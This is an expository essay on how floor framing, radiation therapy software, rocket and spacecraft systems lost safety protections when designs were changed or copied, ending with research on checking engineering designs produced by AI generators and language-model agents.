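In 2008 UL applied a light load of 40 pounds per square foot along two edges of the floor, representing furniture, and two 300-pound mannequins, representing firefighters. This equals about 20 pounds per square foot over the whole floor, based on figures in *A Literature Review of the Fire Performance of Floor Assemblies* (Bwalya, Su and Bénichou, 2022). In later tests funded by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), UL loaded three bare floors with water tanks until the joists carried their full design load. *Fire Service Collapse Hazard Floor Furnace Experiments* (Kerber, Samuels and colleagues, 2012) reports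 both sets of results.

| Bare floor | Spacing (inches) | Load (pounds per square foot) | Collapse (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-joists, 2008 | 24 | Light, about 20 | 6:03 |
| Solid 2x10s, 2008 | 16 | Light, about 20 | 18:45 |
| I-joists, 2012 | 24 | Full, 75.9 | 2:20 |
| New solid 2x10s, 2012 | 24 | Full, 59.7 | 7:04 |
| Solid 2x8s from about 1940, tested 2012 | 24 | Full, 42.3 | 18:05 |

Within each series, the solid 2x10s lasted about three times as long as the I-joists. The I-joists' 6:03 is close to the new 2x10s' 7:04, but the 2x10s in that test carried about three times the load.

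Neither pair is perfectly matched. In 2008 the solid joists had the advantage of closer spacing, and their floor had boards instead of a single layer of wood panels with carpet. In 2012 the I-joists carried more weight because their design load was higher. In a real house, the same furniture would use a smaller share of an I-joist's strength, so the full-load test exaggerates the difference. Even so, these details alone can't explain such a large gap, which arose because the I-joists' webs burned out.

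### Is a 2x10 still a 2x10?

The old 2x8s, which UL salvaged from a demolished house in Ohio, lasted 11 minutes longer than the new 2x10s, even though they were shallower. If lumber has changed this much, a builder who keeps using solid joists may no longer get the fire endurance they once provided. That endurance would then depend on the material as well as the geometry.

But UL's comparison is weak evidence for such a change, because it tested only one floor of each kind and the loads were different. Nobody knew the grade of the old lumber, so UL calculated its design load as if it were modern. The old wood was denser, at 36.9 pounds per cubic foot against 32.5 for the new, and may have been stronger than UL assumed. If so, it carried less than its true full load. The new 2x10 floor also caught fire after about two minutes and drove the furnace temperature above the standard curve, while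 the furnace under the old floor stayed close to it. Moisture doesn't explain the result, since the new wood was wetter, which should have slowed its burning.

Tests from other decades do not show a steady decline in fire endurance. In 1981, White, Schaffer and Woeste burned eleven floors of Douglas-fir 2x10s for *Replicate Fire Endurance Tests of an Unprotected Wood Joist Floor Assembly*. The first joist failed after an average of 6.5 minutes in five floors carrying 79.2 pounds per square foot, and after 17.9 minutes in five carrying 11.35 pounds. UL's seven-minute result is therefore not unique to recent lumber. But two 2x10 floors that Factory Mutual tested in 1974, with a load of about 62 pounds, lasted 12 minutes 6 seconds and 13 minutes 34 seconds. Zelinka and colleagues also tested new 2x10s at full design load, and six of seven specimens lasted longer than 11 minutes. Those specimens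 were pairs of high-grade joists in a smaller furnace, so they are not directly comparable with UL's floor.

These results show that the name "2x10" is a poor guide to how long a floor will last in a fire. At full design load, the times range from 5:30, the shortest in the 1981 series, to 13:34. Kerber and colleagues recommended more research into how lumber has changed, including the effect of newer growing methods.

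### Basement fires

UL also burned floors above full-size simulated basements, using wooden pallets and boxes of polystyrene trays as fuel. With all the doors and windows open, a floor of solid 2x12s collapsed after 11:09 and an I-joist floor after 6:00. Limiting the air slowed both fires. With the doors and windows shut until a simulated fire crew began opening them at eight minutes, the solid floor lasted 12:45. An I-joist floor with everything kept shut lasted 6:49, so it would have collapsed before the crew opened the first door. The I-joists spanned 20 feet and the solid joists only 16, so this comparison is imperfect too. A lighter load delayed the collapse of an I-joist floor by only 49 seconds, a much smaller effect than in the furnace.

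Canada's National Research Council tested floors above basement fires in a full-size house and found that bare engineered floors failed 35 to 60 percent sooner than bare solid ones. Bwalya and colleagues summarize this work and review more than 50 other experiments. In those that did not follow the standard test method, solid floors lasted from about 6 minutes under heavy loads to about 20 minutes under lighter loads and milder fires. I-joist floors lasted from 4.7 to 12.9 minutes. The ranges overlap, so a lightly loaded I-joist floor in a mild fire can outlast a heavily loaded solid one.

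Firefighters traditionally used a "20-minute rule" for how long a floor would hold, but even solid joists could fail sooner. Fang found in *Fire Performance of Selected Residential Floor Constructions Under Room Burnout Conditions* that bare wood-joist floors lasted only 10 to 12 minutes in room fires fed by ordinary furniture.

### Who needed the extra minutes

The Canadian researchers found that smoke, heat and gases nearly always made a house unsurvivable before the floor fell, so they concluded that collapse was not the critical danger to occupants. Their project did not cover firefighters, who arrive later and, wearing breathing equipment, walk or crawl on the floor above the burning basement. A design review that considered only occupants could therefore have judged the I-joist acceptable and missed the danger to firefighters, who were most at risk from a collapse.

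In August 2006, a 55-year-old firefighter died in Wisconsin while searching the ground floor of a house built in 1999. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, describes the accident in *Preventing Deaths and Injuries of Fire Fighters Working Above Fire-Damaged Floors* (2009). Bare I-joists and trusses supported a floor of tile and lightweight concrete with hot-water pipes inside it. The firefighter and a partner struck the floor to check that it was sound, crawled forward one step and fell through, about 11 minutes after the first dispatch.

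UL's tests show why the check failed. In every furnace test except the one with old lumber, the panels on top were still solid when the joists gave way. In the full-load I-joist test, the top of the floor averaged 73°F ten seconds before it collapsed, so a thermal camera would not have given a warning.

US fire departments arrive within eight minutes of a call about three-quarters of the time, but the fire has usually been burning for an unknown time before anyone calls. Solid joists gave crews a few minutes to work, though that time was never guaranteed. Kerber and colleagues list 17 floor or roof collapses from NIOSH investigations in which firefighters died, 11 involving solid lumber and 6 involving engineered wood. These counts don't show which kind is more dangerous, because nobody has compared them with the number of fires in each kind of building.

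### The building code's answer

Fire-service writers were already warning about I-joists in the 1980s. The code change came much later, in the 2012 edition of the International Residential Code, a model code for American houses. A group of fire-service and building-industry representatives drafted it. Under the new rule, builders must cover the underside of a floor with half-inch gypsum board, a 5/8-inch wood panel or an equivalent. The rule has four main exceptions:

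- floors above a space with automatic sprinklers
- floors above a crawl space not meant for storage or fuel-burning appliances
- up to 80 square feet of bare floor per story, with barriers around it to block fire
- floors made of solid or composite lumber at least as large as a 2x10, or others that demonstrate equivalent fire performance

In UL's 2008 tests, a gypsum ceiling extended the life of the I-joist floor from 6:03 (minutes:seconds) to 26:45 and that of the solid 2x10 floor from 18:45 to 44:45. Sprayed coatings helped less under the same light load. I-joists with a fire-retardant coating collapsed after 8:40, and those with an intumescent coating, which swells into an insulating layer when heated, collapsed after 17:50. The intumescent coating nearly matches bare 2x10s but falls well short of gypsum. Whether it counts as "equivalent" depends on whether the manufacturer uses the part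 of the rule that compares it with a gypsum ceiling or the part that compares it with bare 2x10s.

The exemption for 2x10s preserves the old joist size more than the time before collapse that protected firefighters. That time depends on load and apparently on the wood as well as on size. A builder would not have to cover a new 2x10 floor like the one that fell after 7:04, but would have to cover the old 2x8s that lasted 18:05. Kerber and colleagues object that even the 18-minute result for lightly loaded 2x10s leaves firefighters little or no margin, and they recommend covering solid joists too.

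### How the equivalence test got its 15.5 minutes

The test for other joists comes closer to the reason, because it measures time. Under ASTM's *Standard Specification for Demonstrating Equivalent Fire Performance for Wood-Based Floor Framing Members* (2022), a joist must carry at least half its allowable bending load in a furnace for 15 minutes and 30 seconds. The figure comes from a calculation for a bare 2x10 with fire on three sides. The joist fails when its remaining strength falls to the load:

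2.85 × (b − 2a)(d − a)² ÷ (bd²) = 0.5

Here b is the joist's width, 38.1 millimeters, d is its depth, 235 millimeters, and a is the thickness of wood lost from each exposed face, including wood too hot to be useful. The equation uses 2.85 times the allowable stress as a new joist's bending strength, and 0.5 represents the half load. Solving for a gives about 15 millimeters per face, which leaves a strip less than 8 millimeters wide. The method predicts failure after 15.5 minutes at half load and 11.2 minutes at full load.

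Zelinka and colleagues found no published test of 2x10s at half load to compare with this figure. In their own smaller furnace, solid joists lasted on average at least as long as predicted, but UL's fully loaded 2x10 floor lasted 7 minutes 4 seconds instead of the predicted 11.2 minutes. The benchmark may therefore overstate how long some solid floors last. An I-joist that passes the test has demonstrated its endurance, which 2x10s are not required to do.

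ASTM also tries to prevent manufacturers from passing with an unrepresentative joist. They must test the thinnest web and smallest flanges they want approved. If builders may cut holes in the web, each test joist needs at least one hole where the shear force is high. Factory-applied coatings must still work after accelerated weathering and must not weaken the joist or make it unusually corrosive to steel. These conditions address what happens to joists on building sites, which the 2x10 exemption does not.

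### The industry's reply

SBCA's *Fire Protection*, a page from the trade association for makers of trusses and other structural building components, argues that all bare floors, including those with solid 2x10s or coated I-joists, fail too quickly and need a gypsum ceiling. SBCA wants to delete the 2x10 exemption and define "equivalent" as 26 minutes in the standard furnace test at full design load. Its members have a commercial interest in this, because the exemption lets solid lumber and approved I-joists go uncovered while most trusses need a ceiling. But UL's researchers also concluded that every type of floor should be covered.

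SBCA's figure of 26 minutes is weaker evidence for the benefit of gypsum. UL measured it under the light load, but SBCA compares it with times for bare floors at full load, which overstates the benefit. The general case for a ceiling doesn't depend on that figure, because gypsum delays the fire whatever the joists are made of. With a ceiling, the protection no longer depends on an unrecorded property of the lumber.

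A ceiling has to be nearly complete to work this way. In one UL laboratory fire, a truss floor had a gypsum ceiling except for 80 square feet, the largest bare area the code allows. It collapsed after 13 minutes 10 seconds. A completely bare truss floor lasted about half as long in a similar fire, while a fully covered one had lasted 29 minutes 15 seconds in the furnace. UL had not yet tested the 5/8-inch wood panel that the code accepts in place of gypsum.

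## Copied designs that lost a protection the original had

I-joists lost fire endurance because manufacturers changed the joist. Engineers can also lose a protection while trying to keep a proven design unchanged, because drawings and program code rarely include everything the original depended on. The missing items have included an electrical circuit and an impurity.

### Therac-25: software without its interlocks

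The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, trace its software to two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, had made these by adding a minicomputer to older accelerators that could run without one. The computer made the machines more convenient, but hardware interlocks, which physically block dangerous actions, still kept them safe. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Its engineers adapted the Therac-6 software, reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment, and decided not to duplicate all of the earlier machines' hardware protections.

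The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. One part of its program used the operator's entries to position a turntable in the beam's path, and another part used them to set the beam and its magnets. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, but the program checked for corrections only while setting the first one. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons, the turntable could move to its electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

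This happened to an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler on March 21, 1986. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. In April, a second patient was fatally injured after the same quick correction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which took practice because it appeared only when they typed fast enough.

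The Therac-20 contained the same error as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy center, had noticed that the center's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. Leveson and Turner report that after the Tyler accidents, Borger linked the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing their entries and found that the Tyler bug was responsible. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 had kept the beam from turning on, so the error had been only a nuisance.

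The protection was therefore in the hardware, and AECL copied only the software. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained any Therac-20 routines. Leveson and Turner reject the common assumption that long use makes reused software safe: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". The shared bug explains the two Tyler accidents, but not necessarily the other four.

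AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and considered only hardware causes of computer failure. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. A more useful check would have been to list every interlock the new machine omitted and find out how often, and why, each had operated on the old one. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing since the center acquired its Therac-20, so there was evidence of the fault before anyone understood it.

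AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use. An engineer who counts such a backup as independent protection may be repeating AECL's mistake of relying on software for safety.

### Ariane 5: code that was safe on one flight path

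The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system was almost the same as Ariane 4's, especially its software.

Before launch, part of this software aligns the unit's sensors. Ariane 4's engineers kept the alignment running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. This let launch teams restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

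One variable in the alignment calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

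On Ariane 4 the number stayed well within its limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number grew too large. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this type, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and a backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

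The code had been safe because it was used on Ariane 4's flight path. The engineers had partly understood this, since they had considered margins, but the board found no reference to their justification in the source code. The project had so much documentation that the assumption was effectively, though not deliberately, hidden from outside reviewers.

A ground test would have exposed the problem. Engineers could have fed the real unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test because the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to use software models of the unit in full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to assume that earlier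 use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

An easier check would have been to write down the largest value each part of the program could handle and compare it with the values expected on the new rocket. The board wanted to require a statement of these limits for every mission-critical device.

The Ariane 5 failure is evidence against the advice to leave a proven design alone. The project did so and kept an alignment function that the new rocket did not need. Switching the function off at liftoff would have prevented the failure.

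### Genesis: switches that faced the wrong way

On September 8, 2004, the Genesis capsule returned to Earth with samples of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. Its parachutes did not open, and it hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour. Scientists recovered much of the material, and the investigators expected the mission to meet most of its goals.

Four small switches were supposed to start the Genesis capsule's parachute sequence. In each switch, deceleration pushes a plunger against a spring, and at three times the force of gravity the plunger touches an electrical contact. When the deceleration falls back below that level, the plunger moves away and a timer starts. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that the design had placed all four switches backwards, so they could not detect the capsule's entry into the atmosphere. The spare switches did not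 help because they had the same mistake, as Ariane 5's two units had.

Genesis was supposed to reuse the electronics of the Stardust capsule, but it needed extra relays and a motor control board, which did not fit in Stardust's box. Engineers divided the electronics between two boxes and mounted the circuit boards on edge, at 90 degrees to their position on Stardust. They also moved the switches to a different board, partly because its shock mounts would help keep buffeting from triggering the switches too early. This precaution contributed to a rearrangement that exposed the capsule to a different hazard.

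Genesis did not carry over the orientation of Stardust's switches or the test that had confirmed it. The written requirement mentioned deceleration along an X axis but had no diagram showing which way X pointed. Stardust's engineers had interpreted the requirement correctly and checked the result by spinning the switches in a centrifuge. The Genesis team also planned a centrifuge test but replaced it with a comparison of the Genesis and Stardust drawings. An electrical engineer who lacked the background to review complex mechanical drawings made the comparison and missed that the Genesis switches were inverted. Another test showed only that the switches could conduct electricity. Managers learned of the change to the test plan from a single line on a slide, which they took to mean that an equivalent test would replace the centrifuge test.

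Stardust's reputation weakened other checks. Design reviewers looked less closely at the parachute circuits because they trusted the design. An outside review team had only three days to study documents and meet the engineers, and it considered a mistake in an inherited design unlikely. NASA and its contractors accepted a small budget reserve, 11 percent when NASA approved the project, because they assumed much of the design was proven.

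Yet Michael Ryschkewitsch, who chaired the investigation, recalled in an article for NASA (2013) that part of the project team understood that the electronics had changed too much to count as inherited, while other parts never clearly did. According to the article, the Stardust team briefly feared the same failure because its own capsule was still in space. But Stardust had the original arrangement and landed safely in January 2006.

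Spinning the finished box in a centrifuge would have revealed the error. Young and Novack (2017), in *Lost in Translation*, a NASA presentation on testing complete systems, show the value of such a test with an example. If people make a certain mistake 1 time in 1,000 and a test misses 1 mistake in 100, the chance that the mistake gets through is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This multiplication is valid only if each check is independent of whatever caused the mistake. On Genesis, the designers, the engineer who compared the drawings and the reviewers all relied on the assumed similarity to Stardust, so each extra review reduced the risk by much less than the formula gives. The result of a centrifuge test doesn't depend on that assumption.

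NASA's investigators recommended reviewing inherited hardware and software as thoroughly as new designs. They argued that the original designer is usually unavailable, so a team may understand an inherited design less well than one it created. These reviews reduce the savings from reuse, but the investigators expected that having fewer failures would make up for the cost. They also wanted every change from the inherited design to be tested. Such tests would have caught the inverted switches, but they would not have been enough for Ariane 5, where a nearly unchanged unit was used on a different flight path.

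### Fogbank: an impurity that nobody specified

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it to refurbish its W76 warheads, manufacturers could not reproduce it at first. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* reports that this seriously delayed the refurbishment. The case concerns function more than safety, since the problem was to make new material that worked like the old.

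According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the new manufacturers cleaned the ingredients with modern processes that did not exist when the original was made. The cleaning removed the source of an impurity that the finished material needed. The original manufacturers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they had no reason to specify it. Once the new manufacturers understood its role, they could control the material's quality better than their predecessors had.

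The public evidence is thin because the material is secret and outsiders cannot check its chemistry, but the mechanism is plausible and could apply to any product. The cleaner ingredients were an improvement by every written standard, and an inspector looking for defects would have approved them. A manufacturer can guard against this loss by treating each change of process or supplier as a design change, and by comparing a trial batch with samples of the old product. The same precaution would suit materials whose properties change while their name stays the same, as may have happened with newer solid joists.

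### A laser that needed a visit

Sometimes the missing element is skill. In 1970 the sociologist Harry Collins chose a research group that was trying to replicate a new type of laser as the subject of his master's thesis at the University of Essex, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), his later study of the laboratories building this laser, became a standard reference on tacit knowledge.

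Laboratories that relied on written instructions, even specific ones, failed to make the laser work. The laboratories that succeeded had exchanged visits or had close discussions with people who already had a working laser. Those people could build one reliably, but could not write a complete specification because they did not know exactly which of their habits mattered. In conversation, a newcomer could ask about details that the expert would not have thought to mention.

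The study does not isolate the effect of personal contact, because a laboratory that arranged visits may also have been more determined or better equipped. It does show that the written instructions were incomplete for the people who tried to use them. This matters whenever a design is produced from documents alone, including by an AI model trained on existing designs.

Collins found a similar pattern in measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly vibrations die away in it. Russian scientists had made the measurements about twenty years before others, after several years of trying, succeeded in repeating them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, again stresses personal contact, but also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce. This suggestion fits the weak reading of tacit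 knowledge, on which people could write down at least some of what they leave unsaid.

Like Fogbank, the laser is a case of lost function, which is easier to correct than a lost protection. Builders know at once when a laser does not fire, and they can keep changing it and asking questions until it does. A machine that lacks an interlock works normally until someone makes the error the interlock would have stopped. Builders usually judge a copy by whether it does the same job as the original, and this is therefore a poor test of whether it is as safe.

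### What famous failures leave out

These cases are well known because they went wrong. Most copied designs work, and their success is not investigated. Reuse also has a safety benefit, because use has already exposed many of a proven part's faults. A new inertial reference system for Ariane 5 might have contained other errors that years of Ariane 4 flights had already eliminated from the existing one.

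Young and Novack's list of spacecraft with reversed, crossed or misaligned components gives some idea of how selective the famous cases are.

| Spacecraft | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo lunar module, about 1968 | Descent engine steered the wrong way | Fixed before flight |
| Delta Clipper, 1993 | Wrong sign in a control loop | Fixed before flight |
| Galileo probe, 1995 | Deceleration switches cross-wired | Parachute opened at the wrong altitude, but the mission succeeded |
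| TOMS-EP, 1996 | Sun sensors cross-wired | Fixed in software after launch |
| Chandra, 1999 | Reversed or misaligned sun sensor | Fixed before flight |
| TERRIERS, 1999 | Wrong sign in a steering command | Spacecraft lost |
| TIMED, 2001 | Sun sensors mounted 90 degrees off | Fixed in software after launch |
| Genesis, 2004 | Deceleration switches inverted | Capsule crashed |
| Proton, 2013 | Rotation sensor installed incorrectly | Rocket crashed near the launch pad |

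Only three of the nine errors destroyed the vehicle. Tests caught three others before flight, and the missions survived the remaining three. Someone who studied only the crashes would conclude that such errors are nearly always disastrous and that tests seldom find them.

Young and Novack count eight known American errors of this type since 1986 in fewer than 1,000 launches, or more than 1 in 125, but list only seven. Even if the count is right, it isn't a rate for copied designs, because the list doesn't show which of the other components came from earlier spacecraft and the total leaves out errors nobody noticed or reported.

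The record of successful copies is also biased, because it includes copies that have lost a protection but have not yet met the hazard. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and until then it would have counted as a success. Treating 500 patients without an accident rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only an accident rate above about 1 in 170 patients, so a record of that length is much too short to show that a radiation machine is safe.

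The cases are much stronger evidence of how a protection can be lost. Hager reproduced the Therac-25 fault at will, and simulations with the actual flight data reproduced the Ariane 5 failure. In the Genesis capsule, a switch mounted backward could not have closed on any flight. Claims about management are less certain, because investigators who already know the outcome can easily conclude that one more question at a review would have prevented it. The Genesis investigators often wrote only that a better review "might" have found the error.

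To estimate how often copying removes a protection, researchers would need to track every reused design in an industry, including those that never failed, and record both the faults caught in testing and those that reached service. They would also need to know how often each design was exposed to the hazards the original guarded against. Accident investigations cannot provide either kind of data because they start from a failure.

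## Checking designs generated by AI models trained on existing designs

A learned generator is an AI model that produces new designs after training on existing ones or on text and code about them. A team copying a machine usually starts from one original, but a learned generator draws on thousands and normally repeats none of them exactly. Some generators learn only from the shapes and dimensions of past designs. Others are general language models, such as GPT or Claude, that write a program to draw the part. Both kinds can produce a design that closely resembles an established one but lacks one of its protections.

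### Why a close match can still be unsafe

To train a generator on past designs, developers first turn each design into a list of numbers, such as tube lengths and wall thicknesses. They treat these designs as samples from a probability distribution, p, and adjust the generator until the distribution of its own output, q, is close to p. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

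KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] dx

If every real design has a certain protection, p is zero for designs without it. The divergence is then infinite if the generator has any chance of producing such designs, so a generator that matched p perfectly would never omit the protection. But developers have only a limited number of samples and must estimate the divergence. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) explains that the trained generator often produces designs in regions with few or no real ones. In engineering, many of these designs are invalid, because invalid designs tend to lie very close to valid ones.

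The rule of thumb for fasteners shows how this happens. Suppose every part in the training data has its holes at least two diameters from the edge, with an average of 2.3 diameters and a standard deviation of 0.2. A generator that matches this average and spread exactly, but produces a bell curve, will put about 7 percent of holes too close to the edge. If the errors are independent, half of all parts with ten holes will follow the rule at every hole, as will about 6 percent of parts with forty holes.

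Similarity between individual designs is an equally unreliable guide. Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, show two bicycle frames that most similarity measures would rank as the closest pair among thousands. One has a break in its geometry, and the frames' deflections under the same load differ by a factor of more than 100.

In an early result, a generator trained on 30,000 valid ship hulls produced valid hulls only 6 percent of the time. Newer methods have also had difficulty. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a design step by step, broke constraints on nearly every sample in EngiBench, a collection of engineering design problems. *Integration Matters* (2026) cites evidence that a larger dataset alone does not eliminate violations.

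Researchers could count these failures because they had a check for each condition. Nobody has a check for an unwritten protection, so a generator could omit one from most of its designs without affecting its reported success rate. Protections outside the geometry, such as the air that cools a compressor, are not in the training data unless someone recorded them.

### Training with invalid designs

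Regenwetter, Giannone and their co-workers attribute much of the problem to training only on valid designs, which is like learning to tell two classes apart with examples of only one. They worked mainly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator and a classifier together. The classifier learns to distinguish real designs from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce designs that the classifier classifies as real.

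The researchers added invalid designs as a separate class, so the classifier had to distinguish valid, invalid and generated designs. On a simple two-dimensional test problem, a generator trained on 16,000 valid examples produced invalid output 11.9 percent of the time. With only 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples, the rate fell to 2.0 percent.

They also tried twelve engineering tasks, some with constraints from published standards such as ASME's. The table gives the percentage of invalid designs for six of them. The middle column of results is for an older method, in which the classifier treats invalid and generated designs as one class.

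| Task | Valid examples only | Invalid and generated designs together | Three separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Concrete beam | 1.03 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Car impact | 4.78 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Bike frame | 4.77 | 2.85 | 5.46 |
| Heat exchanger | 5.35 | 3.77 | 3.68 |
| Ship hull | 93.97 | 93.54 | 92.05 |

Invalid examples helped on most tasks but made almost no practical difference to the ship hulls. They can also make a generator too conservative, so it produces a narrow range of designs far from any limit. Regenwetter and colleagues countered this by rewarding variety, but in their test problems a stronger reward also led to more violations. *GLUE* (2025), a study of generators for whole engineering systems, calls using invalid examples a partial remedy.

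This method has a more basic limitation for unwritten protections, because someone must first recognize which designs are invalid. An engineer who knows why a fillet matters could make thousands of invalid examples by deleting fillets, but it would be easier to write the rule down. Failure records are more promising because they show that a design is bad even if nobody understands why. But few types of product have failed often enough to supply a thousand examples, and a record of the shape alone would not help if the design failed because of the setting it was used in.

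### Generating a part or editing one

An advantage of language models is that engineers can give them requirements in words. *CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, August 2026) tested how well eight of them write programs for computer-aided design (CAD). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-35B. For each of 300 parts, each model received a written brief and pictures and had one try.

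Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58.1 percent of those solids broke at least one stated requirement. Only 432 programs, or 18 percent, produced a valid solid that met every requirement. The requirements covered dimensions, the number of features and three general, written rules about manufacturing details: walls at least 1 millimeter thick, holes at least 2 millimeters wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their width.

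The models did much better at editing existing parts than at generating new ones. Given the program for an existing part and a request for one change, they succeeded 59 to 72 percent of the time. The generation test required a new part to rebuild correctly as one of its dimensions varied. In 1,071 of 2,330 comparisons between the two tests, a model passed only the editing test, and in 231 it passed only the generation test.

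This is some evidence for starting from the original design. In an edit, features that nobody mentions stay in place unless the model disturbs them, so protections built into the geometry can survive even if neither the engineer nor the model recognizes them. The benchmark partly tested this with hidden checks that certain other features had not changed. But the two tasks were not equally difficult, since one required a single change and the other required a whole part. A fairer comparison would have the model produce the same finished part both by editing an original and by starting from scratch.

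Success at editing also depended on how the original part was constructed. In one large group of parts, where every edit changed only a length or a radius, models succeeded in 247 of 248 cases when the original was a single independent body, but in only 40 to 46 percent when it involved joins, cuts or several bodies. Many detailing rules concern the places where features meet, so models may be most likely to break them in the parts they edit worst.

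A generated part can also look right at one size and be wrong at another. One program tied the base of a cone and a circle of bolt holes to the radius of a flange, a link the reference part did not have. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals instead of 1.15. In 22 of 435 comparisons with reference parts, the stress analysis verdict changed when a dimension moved from its default value. Anyone who plans to make a generated part in several sizes should therefore check the smallest and largest too.

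Starting from an existing design can also produce large improvements. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a language model that reworked an existing stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, by changing about 1,650 dimensions. After fifteen simulations, it had reduced the quantity it was minimizing by a third, for $19 in model fees. The improvement also appeared in a separate, more detailed simulation. Someone had to list the adjustable dimensions before the model could change them, and an engineer who suspects that a feature is protective can leave its dimensions off that list.

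### Repair with an analysis program

Engineers rarely accept a first draft, so a fairer test lets the model analyze its design and try again. Son, Park and colleagues ran such a test in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (May 2026), using Hephaestus-CCX, a set of 50 briefs drawn from patents, datasheets, engineering standards and competitions. One brief asks for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. It specifies the tube size and sets limits on stress, on movement near the driver's helmet, and on buckling when the vehicle rolls over.

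GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted 50 briefs at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the 400 first attempts met all the requirements. After one round of feedback from finite element analysis, one of the 400 revised designs did. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts per brief, along with a planning procedure and pictures of its designs from 21 angles. It spent an average of 68 minutes on each brief and met every requirement in 9 of the 50.

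The score of zero understates the quality of the first attempts. In three of the nine successes, the earlier design mostly had the right physics, and the model only had to add missing labels or mass data. Other repairs required real engineering, such as replacing a steel column that was too slender with a braced box that could carry the load.

Another successful repair replaced a launcher's detailed geometry with a simpler body that the software could analyze and that had lower peak stress. But the same incentive to simplify could lead a model to delete a useful fillet, because small features are hard to analyze. A reviewer should therefore compare the final design with earlier versions and ask about every detail removed during repair.

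Feedback works best when an independent program checks the design. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, connected language models to a program that analyzes beams, trusses and frames and checks them against design rules. The program reports how large each violation is and the direction of the correction, for example that a beam sags 21 percent too much and needs a deeper section. Across 44 cases, compliance rose from 56.8 to 98.6 percent, with no detectable difference between the two language models tested.

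The repaired structures also used about 5.8 percent less material than the models' own unrepaired designs. That comparison does not show that established structures lost anything. But repeated analysis and repair is a form of optimization, like topology optimization, and the program checks a fixed list that includes deflection, stress and slenderness. If someone applied the method to an established design, the compliance rate would not show whether the material removed was unnecessary or protected against a failure the program does not check.

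### Why the agents left so much strength

In one experiment, AI agents left more margin than their instructions required. Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, gave teams of agents a set of loads and supports and told them to use as little material as possible while keeping the factor of safety between 2 and 5. They defined the factor as the stress at which the metal yields divided by the greatest stress in the part. The average factor was 4.04 with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.18 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4.96 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. A rod in simple tension would need less than half as much metal at a factor of 2 as at any of these averages.

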